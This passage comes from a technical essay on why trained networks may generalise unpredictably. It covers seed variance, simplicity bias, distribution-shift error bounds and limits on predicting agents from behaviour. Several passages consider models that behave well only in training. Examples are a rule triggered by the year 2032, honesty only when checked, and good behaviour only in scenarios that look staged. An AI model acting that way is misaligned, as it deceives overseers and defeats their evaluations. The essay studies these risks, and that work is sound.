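| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on standard photographs, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated ones. With 50,000 test photographs, chance would account for a spread of only about 0.2 points, so the larger spread reflects a real difference between the copies. Scores on standard photographs gave little or no indication of which copies would do best on the corrupted photographs.

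BiT was more accurate in every row, so more data and a larger network helped. But its copies varied more than ResNet-50's on altered contrast and on ObjectNet. Neither network's copies differed much on altered brightness.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports on 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, each trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A copy that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will get every such pair wrong. Even the best copy got about a third of them wrong, so none had fully learned the intended rule.

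Evidence suggests that the copies also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the more successful ones used features of sentence structure, while the others used something close to a count of shared words. The paper also cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate loss basins, which are low-loss regions of parameter space with higher loss between them.

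All of McCoy and colleagues' copies began from the same BERT. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and then adapted each version 20 times. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. To see how far the models relied on gender stereotypes about jobs, the researchers compared the models' answers with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. It had almost no relation to test accuracy, so a model could do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype. The seed used in the original training affected this reliance, as did the seed used in adaptation.

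D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Accuracy varied more across the copies when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers also shifted the recorded time of day in the hospital records that another model uses to predict acute kidney injury. This should make little difference, since the injury is about equally common at all hours. Two copies of the model that differed only in their random seed each changed many predictions, but mostly for different patients and times.

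Not all variation between seeds is evidence of different mechanisms. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports adapting two sizes of BERT to another language task 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution, so most of the variation came from the particular sentences in the test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. One of D'Amour and colleagues' results, on skin conditions, is weaker for the same reason. Chance could explain the variation between copies for all but one skin type, and the evidence of a real difference for that type was modest.

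These experiments can also miss an unintended mechanism if every copy learns the same shortcut, because the copies will all give the same wrong answers. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the unintended feature is the best predictor in the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so a model that ignored them would score worse in training, and retraining with new seeds wouldn't expose the problem.

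### The case for simplicity

The main objection to the counting argument is that nobody trains a network by drawing a rule at random from all those that fit the training data. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible rules with equal weight, and nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. Pattern can be measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A yes/no rule for 1,024 inputs is a table of 1,024 bits. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one in a thousand of these tables can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table.

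Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this objection in a 2024 paper on no free lunch and Kolmogorov complexity. They argued that real data tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased towards it too, which is why one type of model can do well in so many fields. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), by Goldblum's co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson, develops a related idea. A learner can avoid overfitting even with a class of models flexible enough to represent almost anything, if it has a soft preference for the simpler models among those that fit. This helps to explain how a network that could have memorised its training data can still generalise.

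One proposed source of such a preference is the way parameters correspond to functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, an unusually large share of parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Even drawing parameters at random until they fit the data would therefore tend to produce one of these simpler functions, and experiments with random search have found that the results generalise well. Another proposed source is the size of the parameters. Under certain assumptions, one measure of parameter size in a common type of network is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

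The ideal form of this preference is *Solomonoff induction*, which combines the predictions of all possible programs, giving each L-bit program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose a method's loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave the actual outcome. Solomonoff induction's total loss then exceeds that of any L-bit program by at most about L bits, however long the sequence and whatever produced it. For a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the excess averages at most about 0.001 bits per prediction. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that advanced AI systems roughly approximate it.

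A preference for short programs also counts against "saferous". Suppose describing the condition E and the dangerous alternative adds 20 bits to a program for safe behaviour. The longer program then starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and the training data don't change this ratio, because both programs fit them equally well.

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more detailed account of how simplicity competes with accuracy. It mostly studies Bayesian learning, where every parameter setting starts with some probability and the data then raise or lower it. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain, each region of parameter space around a good solution has a cost of approximately

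n·ℓ + λ·ln n

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its *local learning coefficient*. Regions with lower cost get more probability. A broad region, where many nearby settings do almost equally well, has a low λ and counts as simple. If two solutions make identical predictions on the training data, their losses cancel, and the odds in favour of the simpler one are roughly n raised to the power of the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, that is about 10,000 to 1.

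### When the simple rule is the wrong one

The same formula doesn't account for which solution the designer intended. If an unintended rule is simpler than the intended one and fits the training data equally well, the odds favour the unintended rule, and more data of the same kind increase those odds. For example, a million more photographs of insects on leaves wouldn't correct a classifier that has learned to detect leaves instead of insects.

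Bayesian learning can favour a simpler rule over one that fits better until there is enough data. Suppose the intended solution has an average loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 10. The two differences balance when n/ln n = 10/0.01 = 1,000, so the simpler solution is favoured until there are about 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that gradient descent need not find the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers. But they cite an experiment with small language-model-style networks in which training approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one, much as the theory would predict. In that experiment, though, the simpler solution was the better-behaved one, because it generalised while the complex one relied on memorised cases.

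*Shortcut learning* occurs when a network relies on an unintended feature that happens to predict the right answer in training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* attributes it partly to the bias towards simplicity, because an easy feature frees the network's limited capacity for other things. Harshay Shah and colleagues tested how strong this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle in each image, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied almost entirely on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, although the vehicles still identified the class.

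This affects the calculation for "saferous", which assumed that safe behaviour has a short description. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a cruder rule that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler. For example, the rule "decline requests that look like the ones people labelled harmful" is short, but it is safe only while harmful requests keep looking the same. It therefore behaves like a saferous rule without needing an explicit condition E.

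Ebtekar and colleagues discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by detecting water in the background. If Solomonoff induction would avoid this mistake given the same information, better learning algorithms might too. If it would make the same mistake, the algorithm isn't at fault, and developers need to supply whatever information leads people to the better answer. Solomonoff induction is thus a useful benchmark, but its predictions aren't guaranteed to be correct. Its bound limits only how much better a competing method could have done, and depends on the learner being able to hedge by giving probabilities. If it must answer yes or no, there are sequences on which it would be wrong every time.

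Simplicity, if measured by program length, also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in word for "grue", the grue hypothesis is the shorter one. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore object to justifying a preference for simplicity by its past success, as they say Goldblum and colleagues do. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to choosing a bias from past problems just as it applies to choosing a rule from past inputs, so Hume's objection applies again. Ebtekar and colleagues instead propose measuring simplicity by how easily a learner could reach a rule from the information and tools it already has. This supports the claim that no method the learner could realistically have found would do much better, which is weaker than showing that the rule will hold in new cases.

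Even if we set Hume aside for practical purposes, as we do when we eat bread, and trust a bias with a long record of success, we would still need to know what bias a real network has. Researchers know this only in outline. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference in parameter space extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training methods. The experiments with seeds also show that the bias doesn't always determine which rule a network learns, since 100 copies of BERT with the same architecture, data and training method didn't converge on one rule. A bias is also not enough to establish a bound. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for instance, has to limit both how common dangerous models are at each level of loss and how far training can concentrate on them.

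### Selecting on more than the score

Inductive bias also raises an objection to premise 1, which holds that training selects models by their scores on sampled inputs. Architecture restricts what a network can compute, or makes some computations easier to learn than others. Training objectives often include *regularisation*, an extra term that penalises some models regardless of how well they score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that this term can depend directly on the parameters. Premise 1 is therefore incomplete, and the question is how much this additional selection narrows the choice of model.

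A penalty on a model's parameters can greatly narrow the set of rules that fit the training data without favouring the intended one. A small penalty on the sum of the squared parameters makes the insect model end near (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) from any starting point, so it always misses the beetle on the kitchen table. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values would eliminate "A or B" and leave the other three rules tied. Both penalties treat the two features alike, so neither can make the model rely on insects rather than leaves. Architecture can build in more specific knowledge, such as that an object remains the same object when it moves across a picture. But Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the field has moved towards architectures with less of this built-in structure because they perform better.

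Developers can also penalise a network's internal activity, for instance to keep most of its units inactive on any one input. This can distinguish between two mechanisms that give identical outputs, which no score on outputs can do. However, training measures activity only on the training inputs, so a part of the network that stays inactive on all of them is not penalised, even if it would control the output on some other input. A penalty on the parameters will gradually shrink those of such a part, unless good performance in training also depends on them.

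Constraints work best when they express knowledge about the task. D'Amour and colleagues retrained their kidney model without the time of day, and it did just as well on the held-out test, so the original model had not needed that signal. They expect constraints to preserve accuracy wherever underspecification is the main problem, because some of the equally accurate models already satisfy the constraint. Averaging many copies is less reliable, since it mixes the good models with the bad. But people chose the constraint that helped the kidney model because they suspected that hospital routines were influencing its predictions. A developer without that suspicion would have had no reason to remove the time of day, because the held-out score would not have revealed the problem.

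## What distribution shift is, and what error bounds survive it

Premise 4 is that the model, once in use, will receive inputs for which the surviving mechanisms give different outputs. Whether this happens depends on how those inputs differ from the training inputs, and some differences are far more harmful than others.

### How a distribution can change

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one group of people's email and then used to filter a new user's email. Here x is an email and y is its correct label, spam or not spam.

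In *covariate shift*, the mix of emails, p(x), changes, but the correct labeling of each email, p(y|x), stays the same. The new user might work in a hospital and get more lab results and fewer invoices than other users, but agree with them about what counts as spam.

In *label shift*, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls target shift, the proportion of spam changes, but the distribution of emails within spam and within other mail stays the same. This can reverse the best prediction for a given email. Suppose the phrase "act now" appears in 50% of spam and 5% of other mail. If 20% of all mail is spam, an email with the phrase is spam with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.04), or about 71%. If only 2% of mail is spam, the probability is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.049), or about 17%, and the filter should let the email through.

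In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same email changes. The new user may want the shop newsletters that the original group reported as spam. The filter would then misclassify them, and no amount of unlabelled email would reveal the error.

These definitions describe how the statistics change but not why. We can also describe a shift as an intervention on a cause, in which one part of the process that produces the data changes and the rest works as before. For example, spammers who want card numbers choose both the wording of a message and the payment page it links to. When they discover that filters catch "act now", they reword the message and keep the link. Two filters, one relying on the wording and the other on the link, may have scored identically until then, but only the second keeps working. Similarly, carrying a beetle indoors removes the leaves without changing the insect.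 If we know which cause will change, we can work out which rules will still work.

### When every input in use can also turn up in tests

The simplest bound for a changed distribution assumes covariate shift. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in testing and q(x) its probability in use, and suppose no input is more than B times as common in use as in testing, so that q(x) ≤ B·p(x) for every x. The error rate in use is the sum of q(x) over all the inputs the model gets wrong. Each term is at most B·p(x), so the sum is at most B times the error rate in testing.

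For example, suppose 1% of the test emails are in Spanish, and the filter gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its test error is 1.19%. The new user gets half of their mail in Spanish, so B is 50 and the bound is 59.5%, while the actual error is 10.5%. If we know the ratio q(x)/p(x) for each email, we can multiply each test result by it and estimate the 10.5% directly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) lists this method, *importance weighting*, as one of two common ways to prepare a model for a new setting (the other is to minimise an upper bound on its error there). But with 10,000 test emails, the estimate for the Spanish half would depend on only 100 of them.

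The bound matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability 10⁻⁸ in testing, so even a million random tests would very probably miss the failure. If the inputs that trigger it become 100,000 times more common in use, the probability rises to 10⁻³. At ten million uses a day, failures would rise from an average of one every ten days to 10,000 a day. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) gives such increases as the main reason to care about probabilities too small to measure by random sampling.

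Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until its checks show that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not trigger the change in behaviour, because other details would be inconsistent, but ordinary inputs would trigger it once 2032 arrives. If an input, such as the beetle on the kitchen table, has zero probability in testing but not in use, no finite B satisfies the condition, and the bound permits any error rate up to 100%.

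### Bounding the error through disagreements between rules

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that can still work when some inputs never occur in testing. Call the setting that supplied the training and test data the source, S, and the setting of use the target, T. For every rule h in a class of rules,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the error of h in the target and ε_S(h) is its error in the source. Two rules in the class may disagree with different probability on source inputs than on target inputs, and the *divergence* d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves, and h* is the rule that achieves it.

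The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on a target input only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Therefore ε_T(h) is at most ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

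To apply this to the four insect rules, suppose 90% of the target photographs are of the familiar kinds, 5% show insects without leaves and 5% show leaves without insects. Rules "A" and "B" never disagree in the source but disagree on 10% of target inputs, so ½d is 0.1. Rule "A" is correct everywhere, so λ is zero. The bound therefore guarantees that any rule with a perfect source score errs on at most 10% of target inputs, and rule "B" errs on exactly 10%. The B-fold bound gives no information here, because two of the kinds of input never occur in the source.

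A held-out test measures the source error. We can estimate the divergence d without target labels by collecting equal numbers of inputs from both settings and training a classifier to tell which setting each one came from. If the best classifier does no better than chance, d is 0, and if it is always right, d is 2. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes ½d equal to 0.9, which leaves the bound almost useless. To keep ½d at 0.1, the best classifier must be right no more than 55% of the time.

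The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error, 4√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where v is the VC dimension of the class, m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If v were 11.7 million, the number of parameters in the image network discussed earlier, reducing this margin to 0.1 would take about a trillion inputs from each setting.

Nobody can measure λ without labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small in many applications, since people mostly agree about what is spam. Concept shift can make λ large. If the old and new users receive the same emails but disagree about 30% of them, any rule's error rates for the two groups add up to at least 30%, so λ is at least 0.3.

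We hardly need this bound if we have labels from the target. A random sample of 1,000 labelled emails from the new user gives an ordinary held-out test with a Hoeffding margin of about 3.9 percentage points, whatever d and λ are. But developers often want a guarantee before the new setting exists.

### What no learning method can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even a clever learning method needs some of these assumptions if it learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The paper considers three assumptions: the inputs in the two settings are similar, some rule in the class does well in both, and the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, the other two do not guarantee success.

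The survey illustrates this with rules that output 1 for numbers below some threshold and 0 for numbers above it. The inputs lie on a fine grid of points between 0 and 1. The source contains the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Because the points alternate, threshold rules can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, and the divergence is tiny. No point changes its label, so the covariate shift assumption holds. Yet the rule that fits the source perfectly gets almost every target point wrong. The bound still holds because λ is close to 1, which makes the bound large enough to cover this error.

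Reweighting the training data towards the target can also greatly increase error on the target. Suppose the learner uses the same threshold rules and the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which gives the wrong answer for every target input if their labels are still 1. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and corrects them all. But suppose the target labels have changed to 0. The learner receives the same data as before, so reweighting still moves the threshold to 1, which is now wrong for every target input, although 0.7 would have been right for all of them.

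Even when each input keeps its label and B is only 2, adaptation can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for a random half of all inputs and 1 for the rest. The source draws from all inputs, and the target draws from only one of these halves. Always giving the same answer would be perfect in the target, so the learner only needs to find out which answer. But unless a target input also appeared in the labelled source data, the learner can only guess. The B-fold bound doesn't help, because either constant answer has a source error of 50%.

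Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the data required in such cases grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. According to the survey, they grow as the square root of that number. There are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so a learner allowed a 10% error and a 10% chance of failure would need more than 10⁴⁶ examples. Most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are easier to collect, but they would still be far too many to gather.

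These are worst-case results, and real prompts have patterns that a learner can exploit. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that any learned representation that helps in one new setting will, in infinitely many others, do worse than ignoring the input, but those other settings may never come up in practice. The theorems show that a guarantee needs assumptions about the target, but not how often those assumptions hold.

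### Shift that the model causes itself

An agent, which acts repeatedly in an environment, can also cause distribution shift through its own actions. Suppose a network learns to steer a car by copying a human driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the training data contain few pictures taken from the edge. If a small mistake by the network lets the car drift towards the edge, the network gets unfamiliar pictures, which may lead to a larger mistake.

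In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound for this situation. Let an episode last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the situations that the expert's own driving produces, let the learner choose a different action with average probability ε. Then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, so the chance of making one during the episode is at most Tε. The other arises because a mistake may take the learner into situations that the expert never reached, where the training error implies nothing about its behaviour, so it could incur the maximum cost on each of up to T remaining steps.

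With 1,000 steps and an ε of 10⁻⁵, the extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the extra cost would be at most 0.01. With an ε of 10⁻³, the bound is 1,000, which is already the highest possible cost. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the bound. A car that drifts back to the middle of the lane by itself will do much better than the bound.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed a remedy. The learner drives, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner then trains on these answers along with the earlier data. If the expert could always recover from a single mistake with little extra loss, the learner's total extra loss grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage, since it trains the agent on situations that its own actions produce, but only in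 the training environment. In a different environment, the agent can again reach situations it has no experience of.

A language model trained to continue human text has a version of the same problem. In use, it continues text it partly wrote itself, so an early error becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Models also change what people do, as when spammers reword their messages to get past a filter.

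### Does accuracy carry over in practice?

Real shifts may reduce accuracy much less than the worst case would, and for a time the evidence was encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested them in and out of distribution. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, on scales stretched near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

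| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-creation of the same test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A re-creation of the same test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

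The models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but those that did better on the original test also did better on the new one. Training for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the training settings moved a model's accuracy on the two tests along the same linear trend.

This result is consistent with the experiments in which D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same network many times, because a line through models of widely varying accuracy can fit very well even if models with equal scores on the original test differ by a few points on the new one. The line is a good reason to expect a much better model to remain better, but it can't be used to predict which of several copies with the same original score will do better on the new test. Finding the line for a new setting also requires testing several models on labeled data from that setting.

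The pattern also had exceptions from the start. In one data set of tissue samples from breast cancer patients, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise.

More recent work suggests that averages hide further exceptions. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of standard shifted test sets for groups of related examples on which the pattern reverses. In some cases, more than half of the test set belonged to a subset where higher accuracy in distribution predicted lower accuracy out of distribution. An MIT EECS article on the same research, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*,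 describes models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

For example, suppose one model is right for 90% of a group that makes up 60% of patients and for 70% of everyone else, for an average of 82%. A second model is right for 88% and 80% of the same groups, for an average of 84.8%. The second model is better on average but less accurate on the group that includes most patients. Because Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets with a reversed pattern, their result shows that such subsets exist, but not that hospitals or other users will often encounter them in those proportions.

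*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the regularity comes from the choice of tests, because popular benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts, in which a misleading feature stops predicting the right answer. If so, the straight lines are evidence about mild shifts and imply little about the beetle on the table.

Success under one shift also does not show that a model will handle another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examined this for the language model OLMo2, on tasks of judging how sentences relate. After controlling for in-distribution performance, it found no clear trend between the model's results on one shifted test set and its results on others.

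### What is new to a model trained on much of the internet?

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen's objection to the assumption that training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in use. A classifier trained on that much data may still rely on a shortcut, such as treating any animal on grass as a cow.

For language models, it is hard to say which inputs are out-of-distribution. Almost every long prompt is new as an exact sequence of words and has a minute probability under the training distribution, so by that standard nearly everything would count. How well the model predicts a prompt's text isn't a reliable test either, because a fluent, ordinary request can combine familiar things in a way that never came up in training, while a string of random letters may be unfamiliar but harmless.

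New combinations of features are unavoidable. If we describe situations by only 100 yes/no features, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. If every token were a separate example, ten trillion tokens of text could include at most 10¹³ of them. Training data may therefore include every feature many times but leave out most combinations. Usually this doesn't matter, because a mechanism that handles the features separately will also handle a new combination.

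Ben-David and colleagues' divergence counts only those differences between two distributions that affect how often the candidate rules disagree. By this measure, an input can be familiar in almost every respect and still be new in the one that matters. Suppose developers train a model to report honestly on its work, and reward only reports they can check. "Report honestly" and "report honestly when someone can check" then get the same score. A later request might involve the usual programming language, files and polite wording, but a result that nobody can check, which is the only feature that separates the two rules.

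Premise 4 is therefore plausible for models in wide use, even if their inputs look ordinary. With so many combinations, rules that did equally well in training are likely to give different outputs on some of them. How often this happens depends on which rules a model could have learned, and nobody has identified all of those rules.

### Training on more kinds of situation

Developers can broaden training so that fewer situations are new to the model. They can vary features that should make no difference, such as the lighting in a photograph or the wording of a request. They can also include decisions that ordinary training leaves out, such as what an agent should do when it could avoid human control.

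The bounds explain why this can help. If an important type of situation makes up 20% of use but never occurs in training or testing, no finite B exists. If developers make it 1% of the data, with the same variety of examples as in use, B falls to 20 for those inputs, and a good test score begins to limit the error in use. New data can also distinguish between rules that fit the old data equally well, as the labelled photographs of the beetle and the hedge do in the insect example.

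But the added data must differ in the respect that matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this in an artificial task with coloured handwritten digits. Colour was strongly associated with the label in two sets of images, and the association was reversed in a third. Standard methods did well on the first two sets and badly on the third. Adding another set with the usual association left a large gap between the worst and typical results, while adding one with the reversed association made the gap much smaller.

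Results from realistic data are more mixed. On the tissue samples, Miller and colleagues found that artificially varying the training images greatly reduced the differences between models at the new hospital but did not eliminate them. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the link between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one.

Like the constraint on the kidney model, broadening works best when developers already suspect which feature is misleading. Otherwise they would have to cover combinations of features, and even 100 yes/no features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Someone must also decide the right answer in each new situation, which is difficult for the unusual and serious decisions the proposal is meant to cover. If those answers are wrong or inconsistent, the model will learn the mistakes.

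Some situations are also hard to stage convincingly. Developers can write a scenario in which an agent gains control of a company's servers, but they can't safely give it that control to collect training data. If the invented scenarios share a detectable sign that they are invented, then the rules "behave well" and "behave well when the scenario looks invented" fit the broader data equally well, and adding more scenarios with the same sign wouldn't change that.

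## What an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs and goals

Four rules fit the insect photographs because a rule can give any answer on an input that never came up in training. A rational agent has less freedom, because its actions have to make sense given its goals and beliefs. If a chess player wants to win and understands the game, we can predict that they will take an undefended queen, even in a position that has never occurred before. If we could treat a trained network as a rational agent, we might predict its actions in new situations the same way.

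Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out the limits of this approach. In their example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess how bears will act as the climate changes, whatever goes on in their brains. We can likewise describe an AI system's beliefs and goal without implying that it has a mind. Its *beliefs* are the probabilities in an internal model of the world that would account for its choices, and its *goal* is the quantity that those choices maximise.

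### Observing and intervening

Bellot and colleagues represent both the world and the system's beliefs about it as *structural causal models*. A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from its causes. Some causes are unobserved background factors, and the model includes a probability distribution over them. An *intervention* replaces the rule for one variable, for example with a fixed value, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

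Suppose air pressure determines both the reading on a barometer and whether it rains. A low reading means rain is likely, because low pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of rain. A long record of readings and rain could look just the same in a world where the needle controlled the weather, so we can't work out from the record alone what pushing the needle will do.

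Many distribution shifts, such as carrying the beetle indoors, are interventions of this type.

### Two models of the same patients

In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. A good outcome is scored 1 and a bad one 0, and the system's goal is the highest average outcome. A variable Z, also 0 or 1, records the patient's blood pressure.

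Bellot and colleagues assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that for each decision, its internal model gives every combination of observed variables the same probability as the training environment does. This assumption is generous but reasonable for a system that has tried both treatments many times and seen the results.

Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart in advance. The table lists each type's outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

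| Patient type | Natural Z | In training | First model, Z fixed at 1 | Second model, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, Z, at 1. Types 1 and 4 have that blood pressure without the drug, so both internal models predict the outcomes already observed for them. Types 2, 3 and 5 never had it in training, so grounding doesn't restrict what the system believes about their outcomes on the drug.

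Under the first model, treatment 0 works for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80%, so a system that believes it will keep prescribing treatment 1. Under the second, the figures are 80% and 40%, so a system that believes it will switch to treatment 0. In the example the first model is true, so a system that switched would expect 80% of its patients to do well, but only 20% would. No one could have predicted this from the system's record in training.

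### When we can rule a decision out

Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* in a new situation if we can rule out at least one decision, because under every internal model that fits the system's behaviour, some other decision is better. It is *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision we can rule out is the dangerous one.

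Their first theorem gives the exact condition for an intervention that fixes a variable at the value z. Let c be the context, meaning what the system can see about the case. For a decision d, let s be the share of training cases that had both the value z and the context c, let m be the average outcome in those cases, and let u be the share of cases in which the variable had some other value. Write s′, m′ and u′ for the same quantities under a decision d*. We can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

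m·s / (s + u) > (m′·s′ + u′) / (s′ + u′)

The left side is the lowest average outcome that any grounded internal model could assign to d after the intervention. Cases that already had the value z keep their observed outcomes. The remaining share, u, had some other value, so their outcomes at z were never observed. The lowest average assumes that all of these cases end up in context c and turn out badly. The right side is the highest average for d*, which assumes that they all turn out well.

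The medical example has no context, so s + u and s′ + u′ both equal 1. Treatment 1 scores at least 0.4, from patient types 1 and 4. Treatment 0 scores at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't rule it out. Treatment 0 scores at least 0.2 and treatment 1 at most 1.0, so we can't rule out treatment 1 either. A better analysis of the same records wouldn't help, because whenever the inequality fails, there are two grounded models with opposite preferences.

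If the decision affects neither the variable nor the context, the condition simplifies to

s·(m − m′) > u

Among patients whose Z is naturally 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The left side is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, below the required 0.6. If Z were naturally 1 for 70% of patients instead of 40%, with the same success rates among them, the left side would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the right side would be 0.3, so we could predict that the system would not choose treatment 0.

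So behaviour in training is a good guide when the intervention fixes a variable at a value it already usually had. It is much less reliable for rare contexts. In a context that makes up 5% of cases, we can rule out a decision only if the variable already had the value z in more than 95% of all cases. If the variable never had that value in training, we can't rule out any decision.

Observing the system in several environments where experimenters have fixed some of the variables gives tighter bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if we know only that something about a variable has changed, not how, no behaviour in training can rule out any decision.

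Some beliefs remain hidden even without a shift. Suppose we want to know whether, in the system's internal model, a patient of one sex would have done equally well if they had been the other sex. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the system's behaviour only narrows the difference to a range of width 1, which always includes zero. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour whether its decisions are fair by that standard according to its own model.

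### What weaker assumptions change

Real systems have imperfect beliefs, and their goals may differ from the score that developers record. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker assumptions. The table gives the lowest advantage that each treatment could have over the other in the system's internal model. A positive number would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means that we can infer nothing from the system's behaviour.

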